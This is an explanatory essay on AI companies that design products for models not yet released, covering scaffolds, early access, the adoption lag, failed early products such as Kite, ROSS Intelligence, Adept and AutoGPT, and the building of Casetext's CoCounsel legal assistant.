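# AI products built before the models that make them work

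## Why companies build for models that do not exist yet

An AI product is software that uses a trained AI model to do part of its work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other developers train the strongest models and sell access to them. Many more companies build products on these models, so a legal research tool and a programmer's text editor may use the same one. New models come out every few months, so these companies have to choose which model to design for. Some design for a model that has not been released yet instead of the best one on sale. At first, their product works badly or only just works, and they expect the later model to make it work well.

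The success of these early products matters to more people than the companies' investors. A stronger model does nothing for a law firm or a hospital until someone builds it into software that the staff are allowed to use and know how to use. The adoption lag, the time between a model's release and its regular use for real work, can last many months. A company that has a working product and users when the stronger model arrives may already have done most of the work that causes this lag. This head start would matter most after a capability jump, when a large gain in what models can do reaches the public in one release instead of several small ones.

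### What an AI product consists of

On its own, a model takes in text (and often images) and returns text. It cannot open a file, and it keeps nothing from one request to the next. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that the surrounding software has to resend the whole history at every turn, along with the instructions and a description of each tool. This software is called a scaffold or harness. If a programmer asks for a bug fix, the scaffold sends the request to the model, which might answer with a command to search the code. The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the history and sends everything back. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the scaffold stops it. A model working through many steps like this, with no person directing each one, is an agent. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) summarizes this as agent = model + harness.

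The scaffold matters almost as much as the model. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares public results on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair real bugs in open-source software. Scores for a single model differed by 19.4 percentage points between the best and worst scaffolds, while scores for a single scaffold differed by 22.8 points between the best and worst of Anthropic's Claude models. The comparison is rough because different teams produced these leaderboard entries in their own ways.

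Users mostly see the interface, which may be a chat box, an editor or a button in a program they already have. Ramp, an American company that sells expense-management software to businesses, gives its own staff two interfaces, which its engineers describe in Anthropic's *Building for the model that doesn't exist yet*. Glass is for people who do not want to look at code, and Inspect is an agent that anyone can summon by name on Slack, the workplace chat service. Inspect also depends on connections to the company's code, task lists, error logs and customer-support tickets, within limits that Ramp's security team helped to set. The remaining part of a product is its existing customers, with their signed contracts, finished security reviews and staff who open the product out of habit.

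### The bet on a better model

In April 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described two strategies for startups in *Sam Altman & Brad Lightcap @ OpenAI*, an interview on 20VC, a podcast for technology investors. A startup could assume that models would not improve and build small additions to the current one, or it could assume that models would keep improving at the same pace. Altman thought 95 percent of companies should bet on improvement, but that many startups had done the opposite. The Decoder's *Sam Altman explains why OpenAI might steamroll your AI startup* reported his warning that OpenAI would "steamroll" any company whose product could not survive a GPT-5 that improved on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

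In the same interview, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, offered investors a simpler test, which was to ask whether a model 100 times better would excite the company. He said OpenAI could tell because some companies kept asking when the next model was coming and whether they could try it first, while others never asked. That morning, Altman had spoken to a company building a medical adviser, which brought a list of the model's shortcomings and the businesses it could open once the model improved.

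Gabriel Pereyra co-founded the legal AI company Harvey, which built on GPT-4 before the public could use that model. In *Harvey*, a customer story on OpenAI's website, he gave founders similar advice to "build for where the models are going to be". He added that they should pick harder versions of a problem, so that a better model does not solve the whole thing as a side effect.

Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, described the same habit at OpenAI, which he called "model maximalism", in the Lenny's Podcast episode *OpenAI's CPO on how AI changes must-have skills, moats, coding, startup playbooks* (2025). OpenAI's product teams wrote scaffolding to guard against errors they could not accept, but spent little time on the model's other weaknesses because they expected a better model within about two months. Weil told outside developers that a product "right on the edge" of what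 models could do was a good sign, and that they should keep going.

Weil likes a product that barely works today, while Pereyra worries that if a problem is too close to the limit of current models, the next model will solve it without any product around it. Both can be right if the better model supplies the one missing step of a job and the rest of the job still needs the company's software, data and customers.

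A small gain in model accuracy can suddenly make a product useful, even if its code stays the same. Weil said that a company builds a very different product around a model that is right 60 percent of the time than around one that is right 95 or 99.5 percent of the time. For agents, the difference compounds. Suppose a job has 20 steps, any error ruins the result, and errors at each step are independent. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes about 36 percent of its jobs correctly (0.95^20). At 99.5 percent per step, it finishes about 90 percent. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so 36 percent is probably too low.

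Altman, Lightcap and Weil were selling models when they said all this, and Pereyra was speaking on a supplier's website. People in that position will recommend betting on better models whether or not the bet is sound. On the direction of travel, though, they were right. Anthropic gave three of its models the same setup on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43 percent, Opus 4.5 scored 68 and Opus 4.6 scored 84, and Anthropic released all three within five months. (Opus is a larger and dearer line than Sonnet, so the first step flatters the trend somewhat.)

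The timing of model improvements is much harder to predict than their direction. Weil spoke of two months. Rahul Sengottuvelu, Ramp's chief technology officer, aims three to six months ahead, and Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, aims six months ahead. A company whose product needs a gain that is two years away has to pay its staff in the meantime. Sengottuvelu said Ramp also has to make its product work today, "because otherwise we won't have a business".

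The other difficulty is that rivals can buy the same model on the same day, and a better model makes a product easier to copy as well as easier to build. A prepared company's advantage therefore has to come from something the model does not provide, and much of what AI companies build does not meet that requirement.

### Parts that a better model makes useless, and parts it makes more valuable

Every component of a scaffold rests on an assumption about something the model cannot do alone, an engineer at Anthropic wrote in March 2026, and such assumptions go out of date. Anthropic had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work too early when it neared what it took to be the limit of the text it could hold at once. Engineers called this "context anxiety" and wrote code that wiped the history and started a fresh agent with a handover note. Opus 4.5 did not show this behaviour, so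 the code was no longer needed.

The same scaffold had split each software project into short sprints of one feature apiece. Opus 4.6 could keep a project coherent without the sprints, so the engineer removed them. An earlier attempt to cut back the scaffold all at once had failed, because performance fell and nobody could tell which of the removed parts had mattered. After that, the engineer removed one component at a time. Code that makes up for a weakness in the model can be called a compensating part. The company spends engineering time writing it, and more time finding out when it can be removed. Sherwin Wu, who leads engineering for OpenAI's developer platform, puts it more bluntly in Lenny's Newsletter's *Engineers are becoming sorcerers*: "models will eat your scaffolding for breakfast".

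An amplifying part is one that a better model makes more valuable. The clearest example is a connection to a customer's data. Given access to error logs, a weak model can summarise them, while a strong one can find the fault and propose a repair. Sengottuvelu said Ramp has removed scaffolding "over and over again" while giving its agents more tools, context and access. It has also been strengthening its automatic checks on new code, since it expects later models to produce far more code to check. Permissions are also amplifying parts. Anthropic advises developers to keep the parts of a scaffold that enforce security, cost or the user's experience, such as a request for confirmation before an action that is hard to reverse. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes keeping customers' passwords and access keys where code written by an agent cannot reach them. Its engineers chose this over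 only limiting what a stolen key could do, because such a limit depends on a guess about what the model is too weak to try.

Data is a less certain asset than founders tend to think. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, argued in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that much private data is only the product of past work, such as phone calls, surveys and worked cases, which AI can now repeat for a competitor. He made an exception for data that customers trust a company to use on their behalf, such as their financial portfolios.

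Hu and colleagues measured both effects. They ran ten open-weight models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families in two scaffolds: mini-SWE-agent, which offers little more than a command line, and OpenCode, a full product. On 300 bug-repair tasks, OpenCode's lead shrank from 18 tasks with the weakest Qwen model to 8 with the strongest. With the strongest DeepSeek model, the lead was two tasks. On these tasks, OpenCode was mostly compensating for weaknesses in the models. The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where the agent has to write an entire program from scratch, and only the newest models consistently gained from OpenCode.

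The ProgramBench comparison used only 70 tasks, and the bug-repair result may partly reflect the years developers have spent training their models on that kind of work. Still, the results suggest that the same software can compensate on one job and amplify on another. The effect also varied by component. On the full set of 200 programs, purpose-built tools for reading and editing files raised the score of Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest Qwen model, by 4.57 points. A component that compressed the agent's history to save space lowered the score by 4.86 points, probably because it discarded requirements the model needed later.

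A new model can also change which parts of the software are useful. Anthropic's scaffold included an evaluator, a second agent that clicked through the application and reported bugs to the agent that had built it. With Opus 4.5, the evaluator caught real problems throughout the build. With Opus 4.6, it was a waste of money on tasks the model could now handle alone, but still worth having on the hardest ones. A company that wants to prepare therefore has to test which parts it still needs with each new model, and it can do that sooner if it gets the model early.

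### Early access

Early access is permission from a developer to use a model before its public release. A company with early access can connect the model to its product, run its own tests, remove scaffolding that is no longer needed and fix whatever broke. Its customers can then use the new model in the product on release day, when competitors without early access are only starting this work.

Developers have their own reasons to let a few companies preview a model. They want to know how good it is, and laboratory tests can show that only partly. Altman called users' experience the most important signal of a model's quality. Lightcap gave the example of OpenAI's video model Sora, where reactions from artists, the press and industry informed the research plans before OpenAI had a version it wanted to offer widely. OpenAI's executives also said they wanted to avoid building something powerful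 in secret and then releasing it all at once. Altman admitted in 2024 that the company's releases had still looked like lurches from outside, and said it was trying to make the next ones smoother. He and Lightcap were talking about releases in general, but the same reasons apply to a preview for a few companies, which is a small release.

Model developers also have a commercial motive for wanting other companies to build these products. Weil said OpenAI lacked the people and know-how to build products for most industries, and left them to the more than three million developers who used its models. A law firm is more likely to pay indirectly for a new model if a legal product already runs on it.

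Companies that depend on early access to a new model rely on a developer that decides who gets it and may sell a competing product. Early access also gives a company only extra time with the model, so a company with no product to connect gains little more than a head start on building one.

### The four stages of the adoption lag

The lag can be divided into four stages. A company first has to get access to the model, and then someone has to build a product around it. Next, the customer has to approve the product, which in a large organisation involves security staff, lawyers and a purchasing department. Finally, the people who will use it have to learn which work to hand over, how to ask for it and how to check the result.

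In a hypothetical example, a developer releases a much stronger model that anyone can use the same day. One company starts from nothing that day, while another already sells a finished product, built on an older model, to customers who have approved it.

| Stage | Company starting on release day | Prepared company |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access | 0 weeks | 0 weeks |
| Building the product | 24 weeks | 1 week, to connect the new model |
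| Approval by the customer | 12 weeks | 0 weeks |
| Learning to use it | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Total | 44 weeks | 9 weeks |

Preparation saves 35 weeks, all of them from building and approval. It doesn't shorten the time needed to get access to the model, which is zero in the example. Where a developer holds a model back, early access helps instead. Early access would also let the prepared company do its week of connecting before the release, so its customers would wait 8 weeks instead of 9. Preparation doesn't shorten learning either, which makes up less than a fifth of the 44-week wait without preparation and almost all of the 9-week wait with it.

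The single week for connecting the model is the figure most open to dispute. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 pairings of models and scaffolds on three sets of tasks and found that the best scaffold depended on the model and the task. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line jobs, Claude Opus 5 completed 36 of 63 tasks in the OpenHands scaffold and only 19 in a leaner one, PI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better in PI, completing 38 tasks there and 31 in OpenHands.

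Some causes were small and mechanical. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action, and it ended 48 runs of the Chinese model Kimi K3 because the model kept sending an edit command with its content missing. The company that owns the product has to find such faults on its own tasks. Li and colleagues compared models from different developers, and moving to a successor from the same developer is probably easier. Even if connecting the model took four weeks instead of one, the prepared company would need 12 weeks in total, still far less than 44.

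Zero weeks for approval is also a generous estimate, because it assumes that customers have approved the product and do not mind which model runs inside it. They may well mind if the new model can do much more, or if the product now needs permission to act where it used to give advice. A new 12-week review would raise the prepared company's total from 9 weeks to 21. Lightcap said in 2024 that large companies adopt new tools more slowly than individuals do, and that an organisation of 100,000 or 200,000 people finds it very hard to keep pace with the models.

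The prepared company's users already know how to operate the product, but they don't know which jobs they can now trust it with, and they could not have found that out before the model existed. At Ramp, use of Inspect spread mainly because people saw a colleague call on the agent in a shared conversation and realised that they could do the same. Austin Ray, an engineer there, said that giving work to an agent that directs dozens of others took "a total mental model shift", much like using a coding agent for the first time. Ramp sets no spending limits on its engineers' use of AI, and some of them build agents for a living, so a law firm might need longer than eight weeks to learn what it can trust the product with.

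## Kite, ROSS Intelligence, Adept and AutoGPT: products that came too early

In the worked example of the adoption lag, the prepared company's customers waited 9 weeks for a stronger model instead of 44. The example assumed the company was still in business on release day. Some companies had good engineers, working software and plenty of users or money, and still stopped before the model they needed existed. People who argue for building early usually point to companies that got their model in time, which makes building early look safer than it is.

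### Kite: 500,000 users and no income

Adam Smith founded Kite in San Francisco in 2014 to build AI that helps programmers write code. Kite worked alongside the programmer's editor, showing relevant documentation and, later, suggesting how to finish a line of code. The first public version took three years to build and supported only the Python language. It was called Coding Copilot, according to VentureBeat's *Kite, a cloud-powered developer environment, takes flight on Windows and Mac*. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, released its own assistant, also called Copilot, in 2021.

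Kite's team stopped work in 2021, but people often date its closure to 16 November 2022, when Smith published a farewell post. In it he described two failures, one of technology and one of business. On the technology, he wrote that the company had been "10+ years too early". Kite had hoped to make programmers ten times as productive, but the best models of the day could not do that because they took too little account of code outside the immediate passage, such as a function in another file. Smith thought a tool that wrote code reliably might cost more than $100 million to build, and that nobody had tried yet. He thought even GitHub Copilot, which GitHub had built with OpenAI, still had a long way to go.

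Smith said Kite had hired its engineers first, then built the product, then gathered users, and had left earning money until last. It took until 2019 to make something people wanted. The user base then grew to 500,000 programmers a month with almost no marketing, but they would not pay. Smith concluded that individual programmers do not buy tools. Their managers might, but an offer to make staff write code 18 percent faster did not interest them much. The team considered turning Kite into a code search product, but after seven years it was too tired to start again.

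Smith also wrote that Kite could have built a successful business without the tenfold gain. This deserves some weight because it is harder for a founder to admit than that the world was not ready. Still, the two failures may have had the same cause. GitHub began charging individuals $10 a month for Copilot in June 2022, and programmers subscribed. Copilot could write a whole function, and programmers were apparently more willing to pay for that than for a modest speed-up.

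Kite already had much of what a coding company needs besides a model, including plug-ins for at least eight editors, software to collect and analyse public code, and a very large number of users. It lacked a model that could take in a whole project and the income to wait for one. DevClass reported in *Kite AI coding pulled down to earth* that the company had about 15 employees. Kite released most of its code for others to reuse. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after Smith's post, and GPT-4 less than four months after that.

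### ROSS Intelligence: a lawsuit during the wait

ROSS Intelligence launched in 2014 with software that could answer legal questions. Many law firms adopted it, and the company raised £6.6 million in 2017, according to Legal Futures' *AI pioneer closes in face of Thomson Reuters claim*. Its users also included students, librarians and people representing themselves in court.

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, sued ROSS on 6 May 2020. It alleged that ROSS employees had illegally copied Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a court decision, and the key number system that sorts those points by topic. ROSS claimed in response that Westlaw was using copyright in the headnotes to act as a monopoly (National Magazine, *The battle for legal information*).

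The founders announced the closure in December 2020 and switched the product off on 31 January 2021. In ROSS Intelligence's *Announcement* (2020) they called the lawsuit "spurious" and wrote that it had stopped them from raising another round of funding. It had also hampered any attempt to sell the company, as LawNext's *Legal Research Company ROSS to Shut Down* (2020) reported. (A federal judge rejected ROSS's main defence, fair use, in February 2025, and ROSS appealed.)

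The lawsuit hurt ROSS mainly by preventing it from raising money from investors while the case was open. ROSS had insurance for its litigation costs, but its cash was running out. After the product was gone, the founders kept the company in existence to continue fighting in court.

The founders' statement doesn't blame the technology, though founders in that position have little reason to. After six years, ROSS still needed investors' money to cover its costs. The product may have been too weak to earn more, or it may still have been growing when the lawsuit stopped the company. ROSS is therefore weak evidence that legal AI came too early. It is better evidence that a long wait leaves time for unrelated problems to arise. In this case, the problem was the legal material that a research product depends on, much of which belonged to a competitor.

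OpenAI released GPT-4 a little over two years after ROSS shut down its service. ROSS had advised its customers to move to Fastcase, vLex or Casetext, and Casetext later built one of the first legal products on GPT-4.

### Adept: plenty of customers, too little computing power

David Luan ran engineering at OpenAI and led Google's work on large language models before co-founding Adept in 2022. Adept wanted to build an agent that could operate ordinary software as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. It showed its first model in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Adept's *ACT-1* (2022) describes a model connected to the Chrome browser that, given one typed sentence, could do a job that might take ten or more clicks in Salesforce, a widely used sales database. The model was slow enough that Adept sped up its videos. In the same announcement, Adept predicted that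 within a few years people would mostly operate computers by telling them what they wanted.

Adept raised $350 million in March 2023, reportedly at a valuation of $1 billion. A year later, in the Latent Space podcast interview *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, Luan said that no model on sale in early 2023 could read a screen well enough, so Adept had trained its own on charts, invoices, receipts and pictures of software. Reliability was the harder problem. Customers would hand over bigger jobs only if the agent almost never failed, so Adept planned to expand the jobs gradually while keeping reliability very high. Adept had enough demand, and Luan said it had no capacity left to take on new customers that quarter.

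About three months later, Amazon hired Luan, four of the other co-founders and several more staff, and licensed Adept's technology. The news came out on 28 June, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024). About 20 of roughly 100 employees stayed at Adept, according to GeekWire's *Amazon hires founders from well-funded enterprise AI startup Adept* (2024). Adept's explanation was that building both general models and a product would have required it to focus too much on raising money for the models.

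Luan was blunter in an August 2025 interview with The Verge's Alex Heath, *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*. Adept had raised $450 million, which had seemed a great deal at the time, but he had come to believe the remaining research problems would each need a computing cluster costing tens of billions. Adept could have sold small models or helped customers run agents on another developer's model, but Luan did not want to do either. Adept was partly unable to wait for a better model and partly unwilling, because he wanted to build it himself.

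A company willing to buy its model would have had a shorter wait, but still a long one. Anthropic released a test version of a Claude model that could operate a computer in October 2024, four months after the Amazon deal. In August 2025, Luan still described the typical browser agent as four times slower than doing the job yourself and wrong one time in three. Amazon's own agent, Nova Act, did better by sticking to simple, repetitive work, and he said it succeeded more than 95 percent of the time for some customers.

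By the time Luan left Amazon in February 2026, four of the five co-founders who had joined the company were no longer there, GeekWire found. Later that year, Amazon closed the lab he had led, according to The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab*.

### AutoGPT and the arithmetic of long tasks

AutoGPT cost almost nothing to start. Toran Bruce Richards, a video-game developer, put it on GitHub on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It was free, and within about a month more than 100,000 GitHub users had bookmarked it. The attraction was that a user could give it a goal and leave it to work out the rest. It ran in a loop:

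1. The user gives the agent a name, a role and up to five goals, such as researching the market for running shoes and saving a report.
2. The program sends the model those goals, a list of commands it may use (search the web, read a page, write a file, run code), the recent history and any older notes that seem relevant.
3. The model replies in a fixed format with its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of that plan and one command.
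4. The program shows the command to the user for approval, unless the user has told it to run without asking.
5. The program carries out the command and adds the result to the history.
6. The loop returns to step 2, and stops when the model gives the command that means it has finished or when the user loses patience.

Coding agents now run much the same loop, so the design was sound, but GPT-4 made mistakes in step 3 too often. The table extends the earlier 20-step example to other lengths and error rates, again assuming independent errors. Each entry is the chance that a whole job comes out right, and these chances explain much of AutoGPT's reputation.

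| Chance that each step is right | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 78% |

A demonstration usually takes a handful of steps. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it completes a five-step demonstration about three times in four, and whoever is recording it can try again. The same agent completes a 50-step project about one time in 13. People could therefore watch impressive, genuine videos of AutoGPT, then install it and get nothing useful.

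AutoGPT's failures were also expensive, because the program sent the history back to the model at every step. At the time, OpenAI charged 3 cents per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word) for text sent to GPT-4. A step that filled the model's limit of about 8,000 tokens cost around 24 cents, so 50 such steps cost $12. With one success in 13 attempts, a finished job would have cost about $156, provided the user could tell which attempt had worked.

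In one respect, assuming that errors are independent overstates AutoGPT's reliability, because one error could cause others. If the agent misread a price at step 4 and saved it to a file, every later step treated the wrong price as a fact. Once the history exceeded the model's context limit, the agent could also lose track of what it had done and repeat a search. The only built-in check on these mistakes was the same model that had made them.

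An agent can finish more jobs if it catches its own errors. Suppose it gets 5 percent of its steps wrong but notices and repairs half of those errors. Its effective error rate is 2.5 percent, and it finishes 60 percent of 20-step jobs instead of 36. If it repairs nine errors in ten, it finishes 90 percent, the same as an agent that gets 99.5 percent of its steps right. A coding agent can find many of its errors by running a program's tests, but an agent writing a report on running shoes has no comparable check.

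AutoGPT was a volunteer project with no payroll, so it could have waited years for better models, but most of its users tried it, watched it get stuck in loops and left. Richards's company later raised venture funding and rebuilt the software as a tool for assembling agents from ready-made blocks. Paid agents were also unreliable, as Devin's weak first results showed in 2024.

### The argument against planning on an unreleased model

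Kite, Adept and AutoGPT were each built for a level of ability that AI models had not yet reached. *The AI Roadmap Priced In a Model That Doesn't Exist Yet*, an essay on the engineering blog tianpan.co, argues that companies should not let a product depend on abilities models don't yet have, because progress is uneven. Developers can forecast quite accurately how well a larger training run will teach a model to predict text, but not whether the model will be better at a particular company's task. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, overall test scores rose, but many users found it worse at their own tasks than the model it replaced, and OpenAI backed down from moving everyone to it.

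Customers also can't control when a model is released. Safety tests, shortages of computing power and competition between developers can all change the date, and the developer hasn't promised its customers one. In an example from tianpan.co, a laboratory released its most eagerly awaited model of 2026 to only about 40 partner companies because its own safety tests had raised concerns. A model that arrives on time may still not suit the product. For example, only a cheaper version that reasons less well might accept very long documents. The blog estimates, without data, that three quarters of such plans will meet a delay, a restriction or a change of form, but none of the three is rare.

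The blog advises building a product that works on a model already on sale, so that a better model is "upside" and not "oxygen". It describes building the scaffold early as cheap and often wise. Ramp's chief technology officer similarly said that a product needs to work today, so the strategy's supporters and critics are closer than they sound and disagree mainly about products that do not work yet.

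Following this advice is not enough for a company to survive, though. AutoGPT would have failed the test, since it could rarely finish a long job on any model then on sale. But Kite would have passed, since half a million people found it useful every month on the models it had, and it still closed because that use did not bring in money.

Supporters of building early can reply that a company need not sell a product that does not work yet. It can put the prototype away, as the makers of Bolt.new did, or raise enough money to last until the model it needs comes out. Shelving a prototype costs little if the company has revenue from another product to pay salaries, but Kite and ROSS had no other product. Funding the wait can also be cheaper than it looks. If each of Kite's 15 employees had cost $200,000 a year (a guess), the team would have cost $9 million for the three years from mid-2021 to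 mid-2024, about what ROSS raised in 2017. By mid-2024, the models that revived Bolt.new's prototype were on sale.

Adept's $450 million would have paid 100 people $300,000 a year for 15 years. It couldn't afford to wait because it was also training its own models, and so had to keep up with the spending of much larger companies. A company that buys its models avoids that expense but depends on a supplier.

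These sums rely on a date that nobody knew at the time. In 2021 an investor in Kite would have had to agree to fund it for an unknown number of years, and a year after the team stopped, Smith still thought the technology was far off. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, has since found that the length of task they can complete doubled about every seven months over six years, and closer to every four months in 2024 and 2025. A company can now use this trend to bet that agents will soon manage somewhat longer tasks, but not to predict when a model will do a particular job reliably enough to sell.

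### What choosing the winners does to the evidence

Most accounts of building early start from a company that became large and look back at what it did, so they don't show how often companies that build early succeed. Suppose that 160 of 200 AI startups build for a future model, 40 build for the current one, and 5 percent of each group succeed. A writer who interviewed the ten successful companies would hear eight of them recommend building early, even though it had not improved their chances.

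The same selection effect applies to estimates of the adoption lag. When a famous company delivers a new model to its users within days, that is good evidence of how fast a prepared company can move, but it leaves out companies whose preparation had already lapsed. Kite's plug-ins could have delivered a better model to 500,000 programmers, but nobody was maintaining them by the time that model came.

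This matters less to the public than to investors, because users in any field need only one survivor. If 20 companies are preparing in the same field and each has a 5 percent chance of lasting until the model arrives, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. (As in the AutoGPT calculation, 0.95^20 is about 36 percent, which here is the chance that all 20 fail.) With 50 companies the chance of a survivor rises to 92 percent, and with three it is only 14 percent. Coding attracted a great many startups, so at least one was likely to be ready when the model arrived, but a small or unfashionable profession may have none.

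Real companies also don't fail independently, because they wait for the same few models and raise money from the same investors. A long delay or a bad year for funding can put most of a field out of business at once, so the 64 and 92 percent figures are too high.

These four are not a fair sample of the failures either. They had enough users, money or publicity to make the news when they failed, and the founders of three of them publicly explained what went wrong. Those explanations are also partial, since it is easier to blame a lawsuit or the state of the technology than a product that people did not want. Most companies that built too early probably closed without publicly explaining why, so nobody can work out the real failure rate from the published cases.

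## Casetext and Harvey: legal products built on GPT-4 before its release

Casetext, a legal research company, opened a year before ROSS Intelligence and sold to the same kinds of lawyers. Like ROSS, it spent most of a decade without a model good enough for what its founders wanted. But it was still in business in September 2022, when OpenAI had GPT-4 ready to show. Within a year, Thomson Reuters, which had sued ROSS, bought Casetext for $650 million. Harvey, which also used OpenAI's models, started in July 2022 with no customers, no legal database and barely a product.

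### What Casetext had ready

Jake Heller, a lawyer who had written software since childhood, launched Casetext in October 2013 as a kind of Wikipedia for the law. Lawyers would annotate court decisions for free, giving everyone a cheaper alternative to the big research services. The plan failed because lawyers bill by the hour and few would spend their time on a free website, Heller said in Stanford Law School's *A Discussion with Casetext Co-Founders Jake Heller, JD ’10, and Pablo Arredondo*. ROSS ended up in court over the same kind of commentary, which Thomson Reuters had been supplying since the nineteenth century.

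Casetext then tried to use software for the work volunteers would not do. A lawyer could upload a brief (the written argument that goes to a court), and the program suggested cases the brief had missed. It found them by looking at which cases tended to appear together in other documents, much as Spotify finds songs. Around 2018 the team took BERT, an early language model whose design Google had published, and trained a version on American case law. They first used it to detect when one court had overruled another, which is hard for a keyword search because judges tend to phrase it poetically. They then used it to build a search engine called Parallel Search. In Cognitive Revolution's *AI and the Practice of Law*, a podcast interview, Pablo Arredondo, a co-founder and former patent litigator, described a demonstration in which a question about a worker fired for not wearing a mask brought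 up cases about safety helmets that shared hardly any words with it.

OpenAI's researchers kept showing Casetext their newer models, and the founders kept turning them down. Arredondo said it took ten minutes to see that GPT-3 was not reliable enough for lawyers. Heller thought GPT-3.5 sounded like a lawyer but made things up.

By 2022 Casetext had about 120 staff and annual recurring revenue of $15 million to $20 million, growing 80 percent a year, Heller said in *Why Vertical LLM Agents Are The New $1 Billion SaaS Opportunities*, an episode of Y Combinator's podcast Lightcone. It had 10,000 clients, including 60 of the largest American law firms, according to the founders in Orrick's *AI Exits and Perspectives*. Casetext had the income that Kite lacked, but customers didn't think they needed its product, a slightly better search engine that was easy to ignore. Heller described visiting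 law firm partners who earned $5 million a year and didn't want anything about their work to change, especially if it might reduce the hours they billed.

### Twelve hours, 48 hours or two weeks

OpenAI showed GPT-4 to Heller and Arredondo on Friday 16 September 2022, ten weeks before ChatGPT came out. Their accounts differ on how long Casetext then took to pivot. Arredondo told Cognitive Revolution that the founders had turned the whole company around within 12 hours, but later in the same interview said 48. Heller also says 48 hours, but in The Slow Hunch's *Jake Heller (Co-founder & CEO of Casetext)* he said it took two weeks.

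The 12 or 48 hours probably refer to the founders' decision, and the two weeks to the whole company's. In Heller's longest account, on Lightcone, the founders decided over the weekend. On the Monday, Casetext's executives came to an off-site meeting to discuss sales targets, and Heller showed them a laptop instead. OpenAI's secrecy agreement covered only the two founders at first, so Heller wrote the first prototype personally, and the rest of the staff heard about it after a week and a half.

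All 120 people at Casetext moved to the new product, later named CoCounsel. Some objected because the existing business was doing well and they had watched Heller announce new directions for ten years, several of which had failed. Heller changed their minds mostly by letting them watch customers. OpenAI allowed Casetext to bring a few law firms under the secrecy agreement, and for about six weeks before ChatGPT came out, employees could watch those lawyers see a capable language model for the first time. Several senior lawyers told Heller that they would just have to retire.

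Casetext also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom tenth of test takers. Heller said GPT-4 beat about 90 percent of them, though Arredondo later gave a range from the 70th to the 90th percentile. Arredondo was more impressed that law librarians, who enjoy finding fault with research tools, called the new one solid.

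### How CoCounsel ties an answer to a real case

On its own, GPT-4 was dangerous for a lawyer to use. Arredondo asked it about a case he had worked on, and its wrong answer was so convincing that he began to doubt his memory. When he objected, the model repeated its answer and gave him a link to a page that did not exist.

Casetext's remedy was to stop the model from answering out of its own memory. Software first finds real documents, and the model then has to write its answer from those. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and Casetext already owned the retrieval half. For a research memo, pieced together from what Heller and Arredondo have said about it, the process ran roughly like this:

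1. The lawyer asks a question in ordinary English.
2. The model breaks it into as many as a dozen searches, some of them in the special syntax that legal databases use.
3. Casetext's own search engine runs them against a database of actual decisions, statutes and regulations, and returns perhaps a hundred results for each.
4. The model reads the results, takes notes on the passages that bear on the question and builds an outline.
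5. The model writes the memo from those notes, with links to the cases.
6. Conventional software, with no AI in it, checks that each quotation really appears in the case.
7. The lawyer reads the memo and follows the links.

The links come from the database, not the model, so a lawyer who clicks on one always reaches a real case. This prevents the citations of nonexistent decisions that have embarrassed lawyers in court. The model can still misread what a judge wrote or misunderstand the question, as Arredondo admitted, and it cannot use a case that the search engine failed to find.

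Casetext wrote steps 2, 4 and 5 as separate prompts, or instructions to the model, and a memo might take a dozen or two dozen of them. Errors compound over a chain that long, as they did for AutoGPT. But Casetext's lawyers fixed the steps in advance, whereas AutoGPT let the model choose its next step. The lawyers could therefore test each step separately against answers they had written, first a few dozen per prompt, then hundreds, then thousands.

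Heller has overstated what this method can show, saying that a prompt that passes even a hundred tests will very probably handle the next hundred thousand requests without a mistake. A prompt that is wrong once in every hundred uses has a 37 percent chance of passing a hundred tests in a row (0.99^100), and would make about a thousand mistakes in the next hundred thousand requests. This is why Casetext's thousands of tests were useful.

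A "trust team" of engineers and lawyers spent its days trying to make the product fail. By launch it had put nearly 4,000 hours into more than 30,000 legal questions. That is about eight minutes a question, enough time to read an answer and adjust a prompt but not to redo the research from scratch. Most of this work was on the law, but some of it only worked around GPT-4's early limitations. The team spent weeks getting the model to return data in a fixed format, and OpenAI later added a setting that did this.

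### Launch and sale

Casetext launched CoCounsel on 1 March 2023. Arredondo recalled about 16 skills in the test version, and the company released seven, among them reviewing documents, preparing for a deposition and checking a contract against a client's policy. The others had not passed. One was a tool that turned a pile of documents into a timeline, and test users who loved it complained when it vanished. (It was back by the following February.)

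Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm with 500 lawyers, was using CoCounsel throughout the firm the day it launched. Casetext had already tested it privately with a dozen major firms and about 150 others. Bob Ambrogi, a lawyer and journalist, tried it briefly for *Casetext Launches Co-Counsel, Its OpenAI-Based Legal Assistant* (2023), an article on his legal technology blog, LawSites. CoCounsel handled a disputed question about public records well and correctly answered two of three questions about a set of Massachusetts bills. It could not tell whether any of the bills would affect newspapers, though some plainly would. Ambrogi partly blamed the wording of the question.

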